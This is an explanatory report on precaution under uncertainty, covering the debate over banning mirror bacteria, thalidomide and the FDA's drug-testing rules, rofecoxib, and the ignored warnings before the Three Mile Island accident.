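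| Step in the argument | What experiments support | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Finding food | Ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients without handedness | That a mirror cell would find enough of them in the wild |
| Resisting phages | Natural enzymes cannot read or copy mirror DNA | Very little |
| Escaping predators | Mirror molecules resist digestion | That predators could not adapt or cope in some other way |
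| Escaping immune systems | Mirror proteins resist cutting and often fail to trigger antibodies | That the remaining defences would fail against a whole cell |
| Spreading beyond recall | Ordinary bacteria and invasive species spread widely | How fast a mirror strain would grow and die in nature |

The firmest step in the argument is that phages could not infect mirror bacteria. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, called this "absolutely 100 percent sure" in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, report that researchers could still recover a piece of mirror DNA from pond water after a year, whereas ordinary DNA lasted a day. But a living cell also has to survive drying and cold, and its handedness does not help with that.

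The immune step matters most to people and is harder to judge. Cooper and Sweere compare it to two kinds of inherited disorder, one that disables many of the immune system's sensors and one that stops it from displaying protein fragments. Each kills 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment, and a mirror bacterium would probably get past both defences at once. Some other defences do not depend on handedness. They could partly compensate if they work alongside the impaired ones, but may never start if they need a signal from them.

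Adamala and colleagues also considered making mirror bacteria dependent on an artificial nutrient, much as Roy Curtiss had weakened *E. coli* in the 1970s. They rejected this because laboratories have accidents, bacteria evolve, and anyone who obtained the strain could remove the dependence fairly easily. A few survivors from a spill were tolerable with Curtiss's weakened gut bacteria, but a few mirror bacteria could be enough to cause harm because they might multiply unchecked.

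Treatment would not solve the problem either. The World Health Organization says in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that a few existing antibiotics should work and that scientists could develop others, but that it would probably be impossible to protect every affected species.

### Milestones and lead time

Two lines of research lead towards a mirror bacterium. Chemists are making larger and more complicated mirror molecules, mostly in the hope of developing longer-lasting drugs. Biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from non-living parts. If they succeed, and chemists can supply mirror versions of those parts, somebody could build a mirror cell in the same way.

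| Milestone | Reached by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Mirror building blocks of DNA and proteins | Yes |
| Mirror DNA about a thousand units long, and large working mirror proteins | Yes |
| Mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material | Yes |
| A mirror ribosome, the machinery that builds a cell's proteins | No |
| A complete mirror genome, or a full set of mirror proteins | No |
| A living cell of ordinary handedness built from non-living parts | No |
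| A mirror bacterium | No |

Adamala and colleagues put the capability at least a decade away because the remaining steps are so hard. Nobody has assembled a living cell from parts in either handedness, and a bacterium would be far more complex than anything biological engineers have built. Most estimates run from 10 to 30 years. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) think a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might shorten this. The estimates are expert judgements about unsolved problems, so they could easily be too short or too long.

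The milestones are hard to use as warning signs because each has a legitimate purpose, so reaching one reveals little about what a laboratory intends. Building an ordinary cell would bring a mirror cell much closer even if nobody involved had any interest in mirror molecules, and anyone monitoring only mirror chemistry would miss it. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that there are "few reliable early warning signs", and that the first successful experiment might also be the moment containment becomes impossible.

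The whole response to mirror bacteria has to be in place before anyone can make them. Ten years is a long lead time compared with the weeks nuclear inspectors have, but it is short for negotiating a treaty, as the talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention have shown.

### Where to stop

Adamala and colleagues recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and said funders should refuse to pay for it. They also wanted to prevent two earlier steps, making a complete mirror genome and making a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. If nobody had taken those steps, anyone trying to make a mirror bacterium would still face several difficult and expensive stages.

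They proposed no new restrictions on making mirror proteins and genetic material for other purposes. These molecules cannot reproduce, and because the body breaks them down slowly, they could make good medicines. The main practical use anyone has suggested for mirror bacteria is to manufacture such molecules, which chemists can already make by other means. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) considered whether the research meets a serious need, whether suitable experts have weighed its risks, and whether anyone can reduce those risks. They likewise found that most mirror molecules met these criteria but mirror organisms did not.

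A mirror ribosome could produce mirror proteins cheaply in a test tube, without living cells, but it is also one of the largest missing pieces of a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues did not name it among the steps to prevent. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland (2026) in *Danger in the mirror* that he would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. That condition would be hard to enforce once the ribosome existed. A ban on making the ribosome would be easier to check, but it would also block this way of producing mirror proteins. How much safety the ban added would depend on how many obstacles to a mirror bacterium remained after the ribosome, which scientists dispute.

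### Doubts about the danger

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones and that the alarm was premature. According to the US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), some participants at the Academies' September 2025 workshop thought natural barriers might stop anyone from creating a self-replicating mirror organism, and others pointed out that there was little evidence about how one would fare in the wild.

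Cooper and Sweere accept that mirror bacteria would probably grow slowly, but reply that even a slow-growing population spreads whenever its growth exceeds its losses. Suppose a mirror strain grows by 30% a day before losses, and loses only 20% a day because few things can kill it. It gains 10% a day and doubles in about a week. If scarce food cuts its growth to 15% a day, it dies out. Nobody has measured either rate, so Ellington could be right about competition in many places, but the danger would disappear only if he were right nearly everywhere.

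Imperiale and Casadevall write that the immune system is "not completely defenseless" against mirror bacteria. The anthrax bacterium has a capsule made of right-handed amino acids, and a vaccine based on that capsule has produced antibodies that help immune cells engulf the bacteria. But they don't think anyone should rely on such a response for survival.

A sceptic can doubt every step and still support a ban on building the organism. Suppose the disaster requires four things (enough food, survival in the wild, failure of immune defences, and spread too fast to stop), and the sceptic gives each a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all four is

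0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.8%

On these assumptions, the true probability would be higher than 0.8%, because survival in the wild and immune escape both depend on the same mismatch. By the cost-loss rule, even a 0.8% probability justifies giving up anything worth less than 0.8% of the loss. If the loss is a large part of life on Earth, a slightly more convenient way to make drugs is worth far less than that. The same calculation does not justify every broader restriction, since limiting useful chemistry means giving up more and removes only part of the risk.

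The objection about timing is weaker, because the warning came while few careers and no industries depended on mirror bacteria, which is when Collingridge thought control was easiest. Chemists could also already use the molecules they had to work out much of the possible harm. Ellington himself suggested at the 2025 workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

Further experiments could narrow the disagreement without bringing anyone closer to making a mirror cell. Cooper and Sweere suggest growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, which reverses the situation a mirror bacterium would face in nature and should give a similar result. Fady's centre has listed low-risk studies, and Fady thinks the first priority is to find out whether immune systems would fail to detect mirror bacteria. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets*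 reports an early result from this kind of work, but a computer model of a drug binding to its target doesn't show how well the drug would work in an infected patient.

### The cost to useful research

Some people in biomedicine and biotechnology fear that rules meant for mirror organisms will stifle work on mirror drugs. There are precedents. The bioethicist Alta Charo told the National Academies workshop that early bans on human cloning often defined it so badly that they covered ordinary laboratory work. She also warned that a moratorium with no criteria for ending it amounts to a prohibition.

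Adamala and colleagues exempted mirror molecules and said compelling evidence of safety could change their minds, but they did not say what evidence would be enough or who would judge it. Their exemption also covers only the research they had in mind, and a cautious funder may refuse anything with "mirror" in the title. At a 2026 panel in Geneva, Gérard Escher of the science diplomacy foundation GESDA argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping frameworks (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). A narrow rule against building the organism would do little harm to drug research. But a rule that covers only the last step leaves no margin of safety if somebody breaks it.

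### Whether the warning spreads the hazard

A public warning may give ideas to people who want to cause harm. Earlier enthusiasts had described mirror life as safe, which made it seem useless to an attacker, but the 2024 paper warned that it might be unstoppable. Church, who signed the warning, has said that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Kalra and colleagues write that one reason someone might pursue mirror life is the belief that it could be a controllable weapon.

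The idea was already public, however. The 1992 letter had mentioned the immunity to attack, and a 2010 *Wired* article pointed out that mirror life would have no predators or diseases to limit it. American, European and Chinese funders had openly supported related work. If the scientists had kept quiet, well-meaning researchers would probably have carried on, and they were much more likely than terrorists to have the money and skill to succeed.

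Kalra and colleagues consider secrecy impossible, because the materials and expertise are spread around the world, and destabilising, because rivals would suspect one another. They also advise the United States to avoid statements that could start a race. Mirror bacteria would be a poor weapon for most governments, since they could kill the attacker's own people and crops. That risk would not deter someone who wanted indiscriminate destruction, but that person would still have to create mirror bacteria, which no laboratory has done.

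The warning has probably reduced the danger so far. People who might have been able to create mirror bacteria lost interest, and although the warning gave hostile readers a motive, it did not give them the means. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* brief predicts that continued progress may make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so accessible to more actors. The reasons for publicising the danger do not justify publishing every technical detail of how to create mirror life.

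### Meetings, refusals and rules

The scientists behind the warning set up a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to continue the discussion. Meetings followed in 2025 at Asilomar, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, in Manchester and at the National Academies in Washington. Participants at Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Cuéllar and colleagues report that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. The National Academies took no position, and their proceedings record the views of individual speakers.

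Much of the later support comes from the same people. The 2024 paper shares authors with the Carnegie article by Cuéllar and colleagues, the strategy by Kalra and colleagues and the primer by Cooper and Sweere, and the Dialogues Fund requested the National Academies workshop. Agreement from the German committee and from Imperiale and Casadevall, who were not among the 2024 paper's 38 authors, therefore counts for more than another meeting would. However, several of the 38 were arguing against work they had wanted to do, and most of the group say they began as sceptics.

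UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but Charo noted that nobody could enforce one. Several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Fady was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not agreed even to a moratorium on deliberate attempts to create mirror life.

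The American ban on federal funding, announced in July 2026, is the closest thing to a binding rule, but it does not cover private money or laboratories abroad. Ireland reports that the people who co-wrote the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make a mirror bacterium. However, Kalra and colleagues note that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell.

An international working group is preparing recommendations on where governments could set limits. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* page lists four co-chairs, including the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen. The group will have to decide which milestones should trigger action and who should watch for them. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe told Ireland that many of the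 people she consults think it is too early for rules, and that she asks them what sign would show it was no longer too early.

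## Thalidomide and drug testing before sale

In the United States and most other countries, nobody may sell a new medicine until its maker has given the regulator evidence that it is safe and effective. The maker has the burden of proof, so the regulator can refuse a drug because the evidence is poor, without knowing what harm the drug might do. In 1960 and 1961 an American official used this power to keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the market.

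### Kelsey's refusal

The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in the late 1950s. The drug relieved nausea, so doctors gave it to women with morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe.

In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency in August. She recalled in an oral history for the FDA that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case for a newcomer.

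At the time, the law required evidence of safety but not of effectiveness. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug, so Kelsey had to keep telling Merrell what was missing from its application. The chemist on the case, who could read German, found mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed thalidomide poorly, which might be why huge doses did them no harm. Kelsey thought that most of the 30 or so doctors' reports were more like testimonials than scientific studies.

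The first sign of danger Kelsey saw was a letter from a doctor, Leslie Florence, in the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960. Florence's patients had taken thalidomide for eight months to two years. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, the patients had developed abnormal sensations in their feet and then their hands, cramps and sometimes unsteadiness. These were symptoms of nerve damage, which Kelsey did not expect from a simple sleeping pill. European companies already knew of the problem, but the FDA did not.

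In May 1961 Kelsey wrote to Merrell that the burden of proof "lies with the applicant" and complained that the company had apparently known about the nerve damage without disclosing it. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, telephoned her boss and called the letter "somewhat libelous", but her boss supported her.

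The nerve damage also led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. Thalidomide could injure an adult within a few months, and a fetus might be exposed for up to nine. Doctors had recently learned that newborn babies cannot break down some drugs, and that hormones given to prevent miscarriage had masculinised some baby girls. Merrell's only study of pregnant women covered late pregnancy. The company offered to put a warning on the label but would not run another study.

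On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Kelsey was surprised, because she had worried about harm to the fetus in general, not about missing arms and legs. She later described her objections as "theoretical". The nerve damage did not predict the birth defects, but it was a good reason to ask what other effects had not been studied. Her requests for better evidence held the drug back for almost 15 months, until doctors in Europe found that it caused birth defects.

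### Why the link took five years

The first known victim of thalidomide was born on 25 December 1956, before the drug went on general sale. It was not until November 1961 that a German paediatrician established that about half the mothers of deformed children had taken it early in pregnancy. Drugs that damage a fetus usually make the mother ill too, but thalidomide harmed the fetus at doses that hardly affected the mother. *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* reports that routine tests on rodents had found the drug non-toxic.

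A mistaken comparison also hid the link. Another investigator, H. Weicker, wrote to American hospitals to ask whether they had seen the same deformities. Only Cincinnati, where Merrell was based, had seen them. But Weicker thought thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, so he took the lack of cases elsewhere as evidence that the drug was not to blame. Murray had similarly told Kelsey that any problem in pregnancy would have come to light because so many people had used the drug. Wide use makes a harm easier to find only if someone compares people who took the drug with people who did not.

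Estimates put the number of affected children at more than 10,000 worldwide, but the true figure is unknown. It would be higher if it included miscarriages and stillbirths that nobody connected with the drug.

### The American victims

Some American women took thalidomide even though it had not been approved for sale. Companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for testing, and Merrell did this partly for marketing. It told many doctors that approval was close and that they need not worry much about keeping records. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, over 1,200 doctors gave more than 2.5 million tablets to about 20,000 patients.

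The FDA believed that only 30 or 40 doctors had the drug. In December 1961 Merrell sent its first warning to roughly that group. The other doctors who had the drug did not hear until February or March 1962, and the FDA did not get the full list of doctors until late April. Meanwhile, some doctors did not know they had a reason to stop giving the drug to pregnant women.

| Source | Pregnant patients in the US trials | Affected births in the US |
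|---|---|---|
| Embryo Project Encyclopedia | At least 207 | 17 |
| Scientific American, citing the FDA | 624 | 17 |
| US Thalidomide Survivors | No figure | About 100 members born with disabilities |

The figure of 624 comes from Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*. In about half of the 17 official cases, the mother had obtained the drug abroad. US Thalidomide Survivors (2023), a group whose members believe their mothers took American-made tablets, accuses the FDA of knowingly publishing a false count. The writer Jennifer Vanderbes also concluded that there were at least ten times as many victims as previously thought, according to Scientific American's *Wonder Drug Explores Thalidomide's Secret History and Harms in the U.S.*

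Kelsey accepted that the official count was incomplete, because doctors had handed out tablets casually and patients often did not know what they were taking. But she doubted there were many more cases, since similar deformities have other causes. The count is almost certainly too low, though it is hard to say by how much without the records that Merrell told doctors they did not need to keep.

### The 1962 law and staged trials

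Congress had been arguing over drug law for five or six years. After newspapers reported Kelsey's refusal and how widely Merrell had distributed the drug, Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962. Makers now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and a drug was no longer approved automatically if the FDA did not respond. Doctors had to obtain patients' consent before giving them an experimental drug.

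The amendments, and the regulations that followed in 1963, also moved the first check from the start of sales to the start of human testing. Before giving a drug to anyone, a company had to send the FDA the drug's chemistry, the results of animal tests, the trial plan and the names of the doctors involved. It also had to report alarming side effects immediately. The FDA would therefore know who had a drug, and could stop a trial that looked dangerous.

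Companies now normally test a drug in three phases. In phase 1, they give it to perhaps 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in several hundred to 3,000 patients. They move to a larger group only if the results from the smaller one justify it.

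Suppose a drug seriously harms 1 person in 10. A phase 1 trial of 50 people would harm about 5, and the chance that it would harm nobody is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The company would almost certainly stop there. If it had started with 3,000 people, it would have harmed about 300, and if it had distributed the drug as widely as Merrell distributed thalidomide, it would have harmed about 2,000.

Staged trials might not have revealed thalidomide's harm to fetuses, because the rodent tests showed no harm and the early phases would probably have included no pregnant women. Trials lasting several months would have had a better chance of revealing the nerve damage. Staged trials would also have kept the tablets away from most of the 20,000 people who received them.

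### What a clean test can rule out

Even a well-run trial in which nobody comes to harm leaves room for a harm that is too rare to have shown up. If a drug harms each person with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it harms none of *n* people is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

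Taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were any higher than this, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5%. Aircraft engineers use the same equation to schedule inspections, counting checks instead of patients. It applies to any test with a clean result, whether the subjects are patients, mice or volunteers attempting a dangerous task with an AI model's help.

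| People tested, none harmed | Highest plausible rate of harm | People harmed at that rate if a million take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 in 100 | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

A trial of 3,000 people has about a 5% chance of missing a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 people, and about a 74% chance of missing one that affects 1 in 10,000. Few companies could afford a trial large enough to do much better.

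The formula also makes many trials look more reassuring than they are, because *n* should include only people who could have suffered the harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can be applied separately to subgroups, such as one sex or age group. Thalidomide damages limbs early in pregnancy, so Merrell's study of late pregnancy had an *n* of zero for that harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask of any claim of no harm how thoroughly anyone looked and for how long. A doctor who kept no records could have treated any number of patients and reported no harm.

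### Rofecoxib

Some harms are common enough to appear in a trial but hard to recognise, because people also suffer them without taking the drug. Nearly every doctor who saw several babies born without arms would suspect a cause, but an elderly patient's heart attack would not seem unusual. Researchers can detect an increase in such harms only by comparing similar groups of people who did and did not take the drug.

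Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was an arthritis painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. American and European regulators approved it in 1999. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* points out that the trials of its effectiveness had largely excluded people with heart and kidney disease. Yet in Western Australia in 2000, 69% of arthritis patients aged 65 and over who were prescribed arthritis drugs were also prescribed cardiovascular drugs. The trials therefore included few of the people most likely to be harmed, even though many such people used the drug.

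A warning came within about a year. Merck's VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that rofecoxib roughly halved serious damage to the gut, but that more patients taking it had heart attacks. According to Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, the heart attack rates were 0.5% with rofecoxib and 0.1% with naproxen, or about 20 heart attacks against 4.

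The researchers suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. But naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks to explain the whole difference, far more than aspirin prevents. Regulators added a warning to the label in April 2002. In September 2004 a second trial, APPROVe, found more heart attacks and strokes with rofecoxib than with a placebo after 18 months of treatment, and Merck withdrew the drug that month.

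By then over 80 million people had taken rofecoxib. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, estimate that it could have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes. They multiplied the number of users by the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in the APPROVe trial. The estimate is probably too high, because patients in the trial took the drug for a long time, while many ordinary users took it only when they were in pain.

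After approval, regulators had relied mainly on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported, and people are unlikely to report a heart attack as a side effect unless they already suspect the drug. The team therefore tested whether British medical records could have revealed the danger of rofecoxib sooner. For about 3,200 users who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, they compared each person's use of the drug in the three months before the event with the same person's use in earlier periods. Patients had been taking it in 42% of the periods just before an event and 29% of the earlier ones. The link was statistically significant using only the first two years of records, more than three years before Merck withdrew the drug.

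That result benefits from hindsight, since the team knew which drug and which harm to look for. A search of every drug for every illness would turn up many false alarms. The method overstates the danger when prescriptions are rising, as they usually are for a new drug. The estimate for the first two years (nearly four times the normal risk) is therefore less reliable than the 83% increase over the whole period. A more conventional comparison between patients needed three years of data. But Patadia's team, using a method that does not start from a suspected harm, still found the heart attacks in European records four years before they stood out in voluntary reports.

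Monitoring can cover millions of patients, including those trials exclude, so it can detect harms that no affordable trial would. But it detects a harm only after people have suffered it, so it cannot replace the earlier checks.

### The cost of waiting

Strict approval rules can also kill people by keeping a useful drug from patients who need it. Officials have an incentive to overlook these deaths, because patients who died waiting for a good drug are much harder to identify than those harmed by a dangerous drug that officials approved. Companies, by contrast, push for quick approval. Merrell kept telling Kelsey that it wanted thalidomide on sale before Christmas, when sedatives sold best.

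The right amount of caution depends on the drug. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, another trial would take two years, and there is a 5% chance that the drug has a hidden harm that would kill 10,000 people before anyone noticed. The trial would save at most 500 lives on average (5% of 10,000), but the delay would cause about 1,900 deaths (95% of 2,000). Approving the drug now and monitoring it closely would be better. When a sleeping pill has several rivals already on sale, delaying it does very little harm, so Kelsey's decision was right even given what she knew in early 1961.

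The FDA has followed similar reasoning since at least 1988, when it adopted rules that allow more flexibility for drugs that treat life-threatening and severely debilitating diseases. Many patients with these diseases have told the agency that they would accept less certainty to get treatment earlier.

Thalidomide also led to a less obvious harm. Waggoner and Lyerly, in *Clinical Trials in Pregnancy and the “Shadows of Thalidomide”*, write that researchers routinely exclude pregnant women from trials, so doctors know little about how most drugs affect them. Pregnant women still get ill and take medicines. Excluding them protects the fetus during the trial, but any harmful effects then emerge in ordinary medical practice, where nobody may be recording them.

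### The American standard in 2026

The law still requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. For decades the FDA usually took this to mean two well-controlled trials. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and a colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. Under *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft the FDA published in June, the single trial should generally be highly persuasive, or the company should have strong supporting evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease.

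According to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*, the change shifts the burden of justification from companies, which used to have to explain why one trial was enough, to the FDA, which will now have to decide that a second is warranted. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one had already been the most common number of studies behind a new approval since 2017. AJMC expects the new default mainly to affect drugs for common diseases, because cancer and rare-disease drugs often needed only one trial already.

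The second trial was meant to catch false positives. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial passes 90% of the effective drugs and 2.5% of the ineffective ones. After one trial, 90 effective drugs and about 22 ineffective ones pass, so about 20% of the drugs that pass don't work. After a second independent trial, 81 effective drugs and fewer than one ineffective drug remain. The second trial also rejects nine effective drugs and delays the rest.

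Makary and Prasad replied that a better understanding of how drugs work can now replace the second trial without lowering the standard (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The FDA can also set a stricter statistical threshold for the single trial, and the draft says it may need to when there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work. However, a stricter threshold does not correct a flaw in the trial's design. The draft says that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive, because a hidden flaw is less likely to affect both. VIGOR had such a flaw, the lack of a placebo group, and only a trial with a different design settled the question.

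The rule changes only how companies prove that a drug works, but it could also weaken the evidence on safety. If a company runs one trial of 1,500 people instead of two, the number of people given the drug, *n*, falls from 3,000 to 1,500. If none of them suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 500, double the limit with two trials. The FDA acknowledges that a trial big enough to show a benefit may be too small or too short to show safety, and says it may then require a larger, longer or additional trial.

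How often it will do so is uncertain, because the draft is not binding and the agency's leadership keeps changing. Makary resigned in May, and his acting successor submitted a resignation effective 4 December, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). Sara Brenner, the next acting commissioner, will have to decide how much evidence to ask for.

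## Warnings before the Three Mile Island accident

Engineers cannot test a nuclear power plant by letting its fuel melt, so they learn about serious accidents largely from near misses, events that would have caused harm if something else had also gone wrong. On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve and a series of mistakes wrecked one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A plant in Ohio had gone through much the same sequence 18 months earlier without serious damage. Several engineers understood what that near miss meant and warned colleagues in writing, but nobody passed the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

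### How a reactor can drain while it looks full

Both plants had pressurised water reactors, in which pumps push water past the fuel to carry away its heat. High pressure, about 150 times that of the atmosphere, keeps the water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser controls this pressure. It holds water with a cushion of steam above it. A relief valve at the top opens when the pressure gets too high and should close when it falls again.

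Operators at the time had no gauge for the water in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser. This normally works because the pressuriser is the only part of the system that contains steam, so if there is water in it, the rest of the system should be full.

A relief valve that sticks open makes the water level in the pressuriser misleading. As steam escapes, the pressure drops until the hot water around the fuel starts to boil. Steam takes up far more room than the water it came from, so it pushes water through the pipes into the pressuriser and towards the open valve. The level rises even though the system is losing water. Similarly, when someone opens a warm bottle of fizzy drink, bubbles form throughout the liquid and push it up the neck, so the bottle looks full while it is losing liquid.

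Operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely with water, which they called "going solid". Without a cushion of steam, a small change in temperature can cause a damaging jump in pressure. Operators therefore saw a rising water level as a reason to add less water, even when the reactor needed more. They could have discovered that the reactor's water was boiling by comparing its temperature with its pressure, but the control room at Three Mile Island had no instrument that did this.

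### The near miss at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, was six months old and running at 9% of full power. Its reactor came from Babcock & Wilcox, which also supplied Three Mile Island. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record, *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, describes how a false signal closed a valve and cut off the water to one of the steam generators that take heat from the reactor. The pressure rose, and the relief valve, whose control circuit was missing a relay, opened and closed nine times before sticking open. The operator shut down the reactor, but within six minutes the cooling water had reached boiling point, and the pressuriser level rose to its maximum.

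The operators cut back the emergency cooling, apparently because the pressuriser looked full. For the first 20 minutes, the crew and plant behaved almost exactly as those at Three Mile Island later would, according to Mike Derivan's *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. Derivan, the shift supervisor, then realised what was wrong, and the crew stopped the leak by closing a backup valve.

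The plant installed the missing relay, monitored the system that had sent the false signal and planned extra alarms. These measures dealt with faulty equipment at one plant but not with the operators' mistake, which was more likely to recur elsewhere because other crews had learned the same rule about going solid.

### Memos without an answer

Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox took the mistake more seriously. Joseph Kelly, who had gone to Davis-Besse to investigate, wrote to managers in November 1977 proposing guidance on when operators could turn off the emergency pumps. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who led the company's analysis of emergency cooling, made the same request more forcefully. He warned that if the Davis-Besse reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the water would have fallen below the top of the fuel.

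The department that dealt with customers objected that if operators left the pumps running, the system might go solid and suffer damage. In August 1978 a manager there asked another department whether this was a real danger. The manager got no clear answer, and the company had still not sent the plants any new instructions when the accident happened. The objection was reasonable, and the company's engineers could probably have settled it within days. But nobody was responsible for making sure they did, and each person who passed the question on could assume someone else was dealing with it.

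Other warnings also failed to reach the plants. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), led by John Kemeny, found that an NRC official had pointed out the likely operator error in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had independently worked out how the pressuriser level could rise while the pressure fell. The manufacturer, the NRC and its advisory committee all received this analysis, but none alerted the plants. Relief valves had also stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers.

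The commission called this a lack of "closure". People raised safety problems and sometimes studied them, but did not follow them through to a decision or tell those who most needed to know. The accident came 18 months after the near miss and 13 months after Dunn's memo, and a letter to the plants would have taken a few weeks at most.

Complacency probably contributed. Nuclear plants had run for years with no evidence that they had hurt any member of the public, and the commission thought that belief in their safety had grown into a conviction. But American plants had accumulated only a little over 400 reactor-years of operation. By the 3/*n* rule used for drug trials, a clean record of that length is consistent with harmful accidents as often as once every 133 reactor-years, or about once every two years with the 72 reactors then operating.

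A 1974 government study had already shown that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks that designers and regulators concentrated on, and could do as much damage. The commission concluded from the study's figures that people should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within 400 reactor-years of operation. The NRC had not used the study systematically when it reviewed plant designs.

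### The accident of 28 March 1979

At 4 a.m. the pumps that supplied the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The pressure rose, the relief valve opened, and eight seconds later the reactor shut itself down, all as designed. The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the power holding it open was off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

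More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. The printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. Craig Faust, one of the two operators in the room, later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because "it wasn't giving us any useful information". The plant's architect-engineers had recognised during design that too many alarms would be dangerous, but they never resolved the problem.

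The emergency pumps started automatically and could supply about 3,800 litres of water a minute. The operators saw the pressuriser level rising and cut the flow to less than 380. In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 120,000 litres, more than a third of its capacity, or an average of

120,000 / 100 = 1,200 litres a minute

The pumps would have replaced this loss three times over at full flow, but they replaced less than a third of it at the reduced flow.

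| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Power before shutdown | 9% | 97% |
| Relief valve open | 20 to 25 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Response to rising pressuriser level | Operators cut emergency cooling | Operators cut emergency cooling |
| Damage to fuel | None of consequence | Severe |

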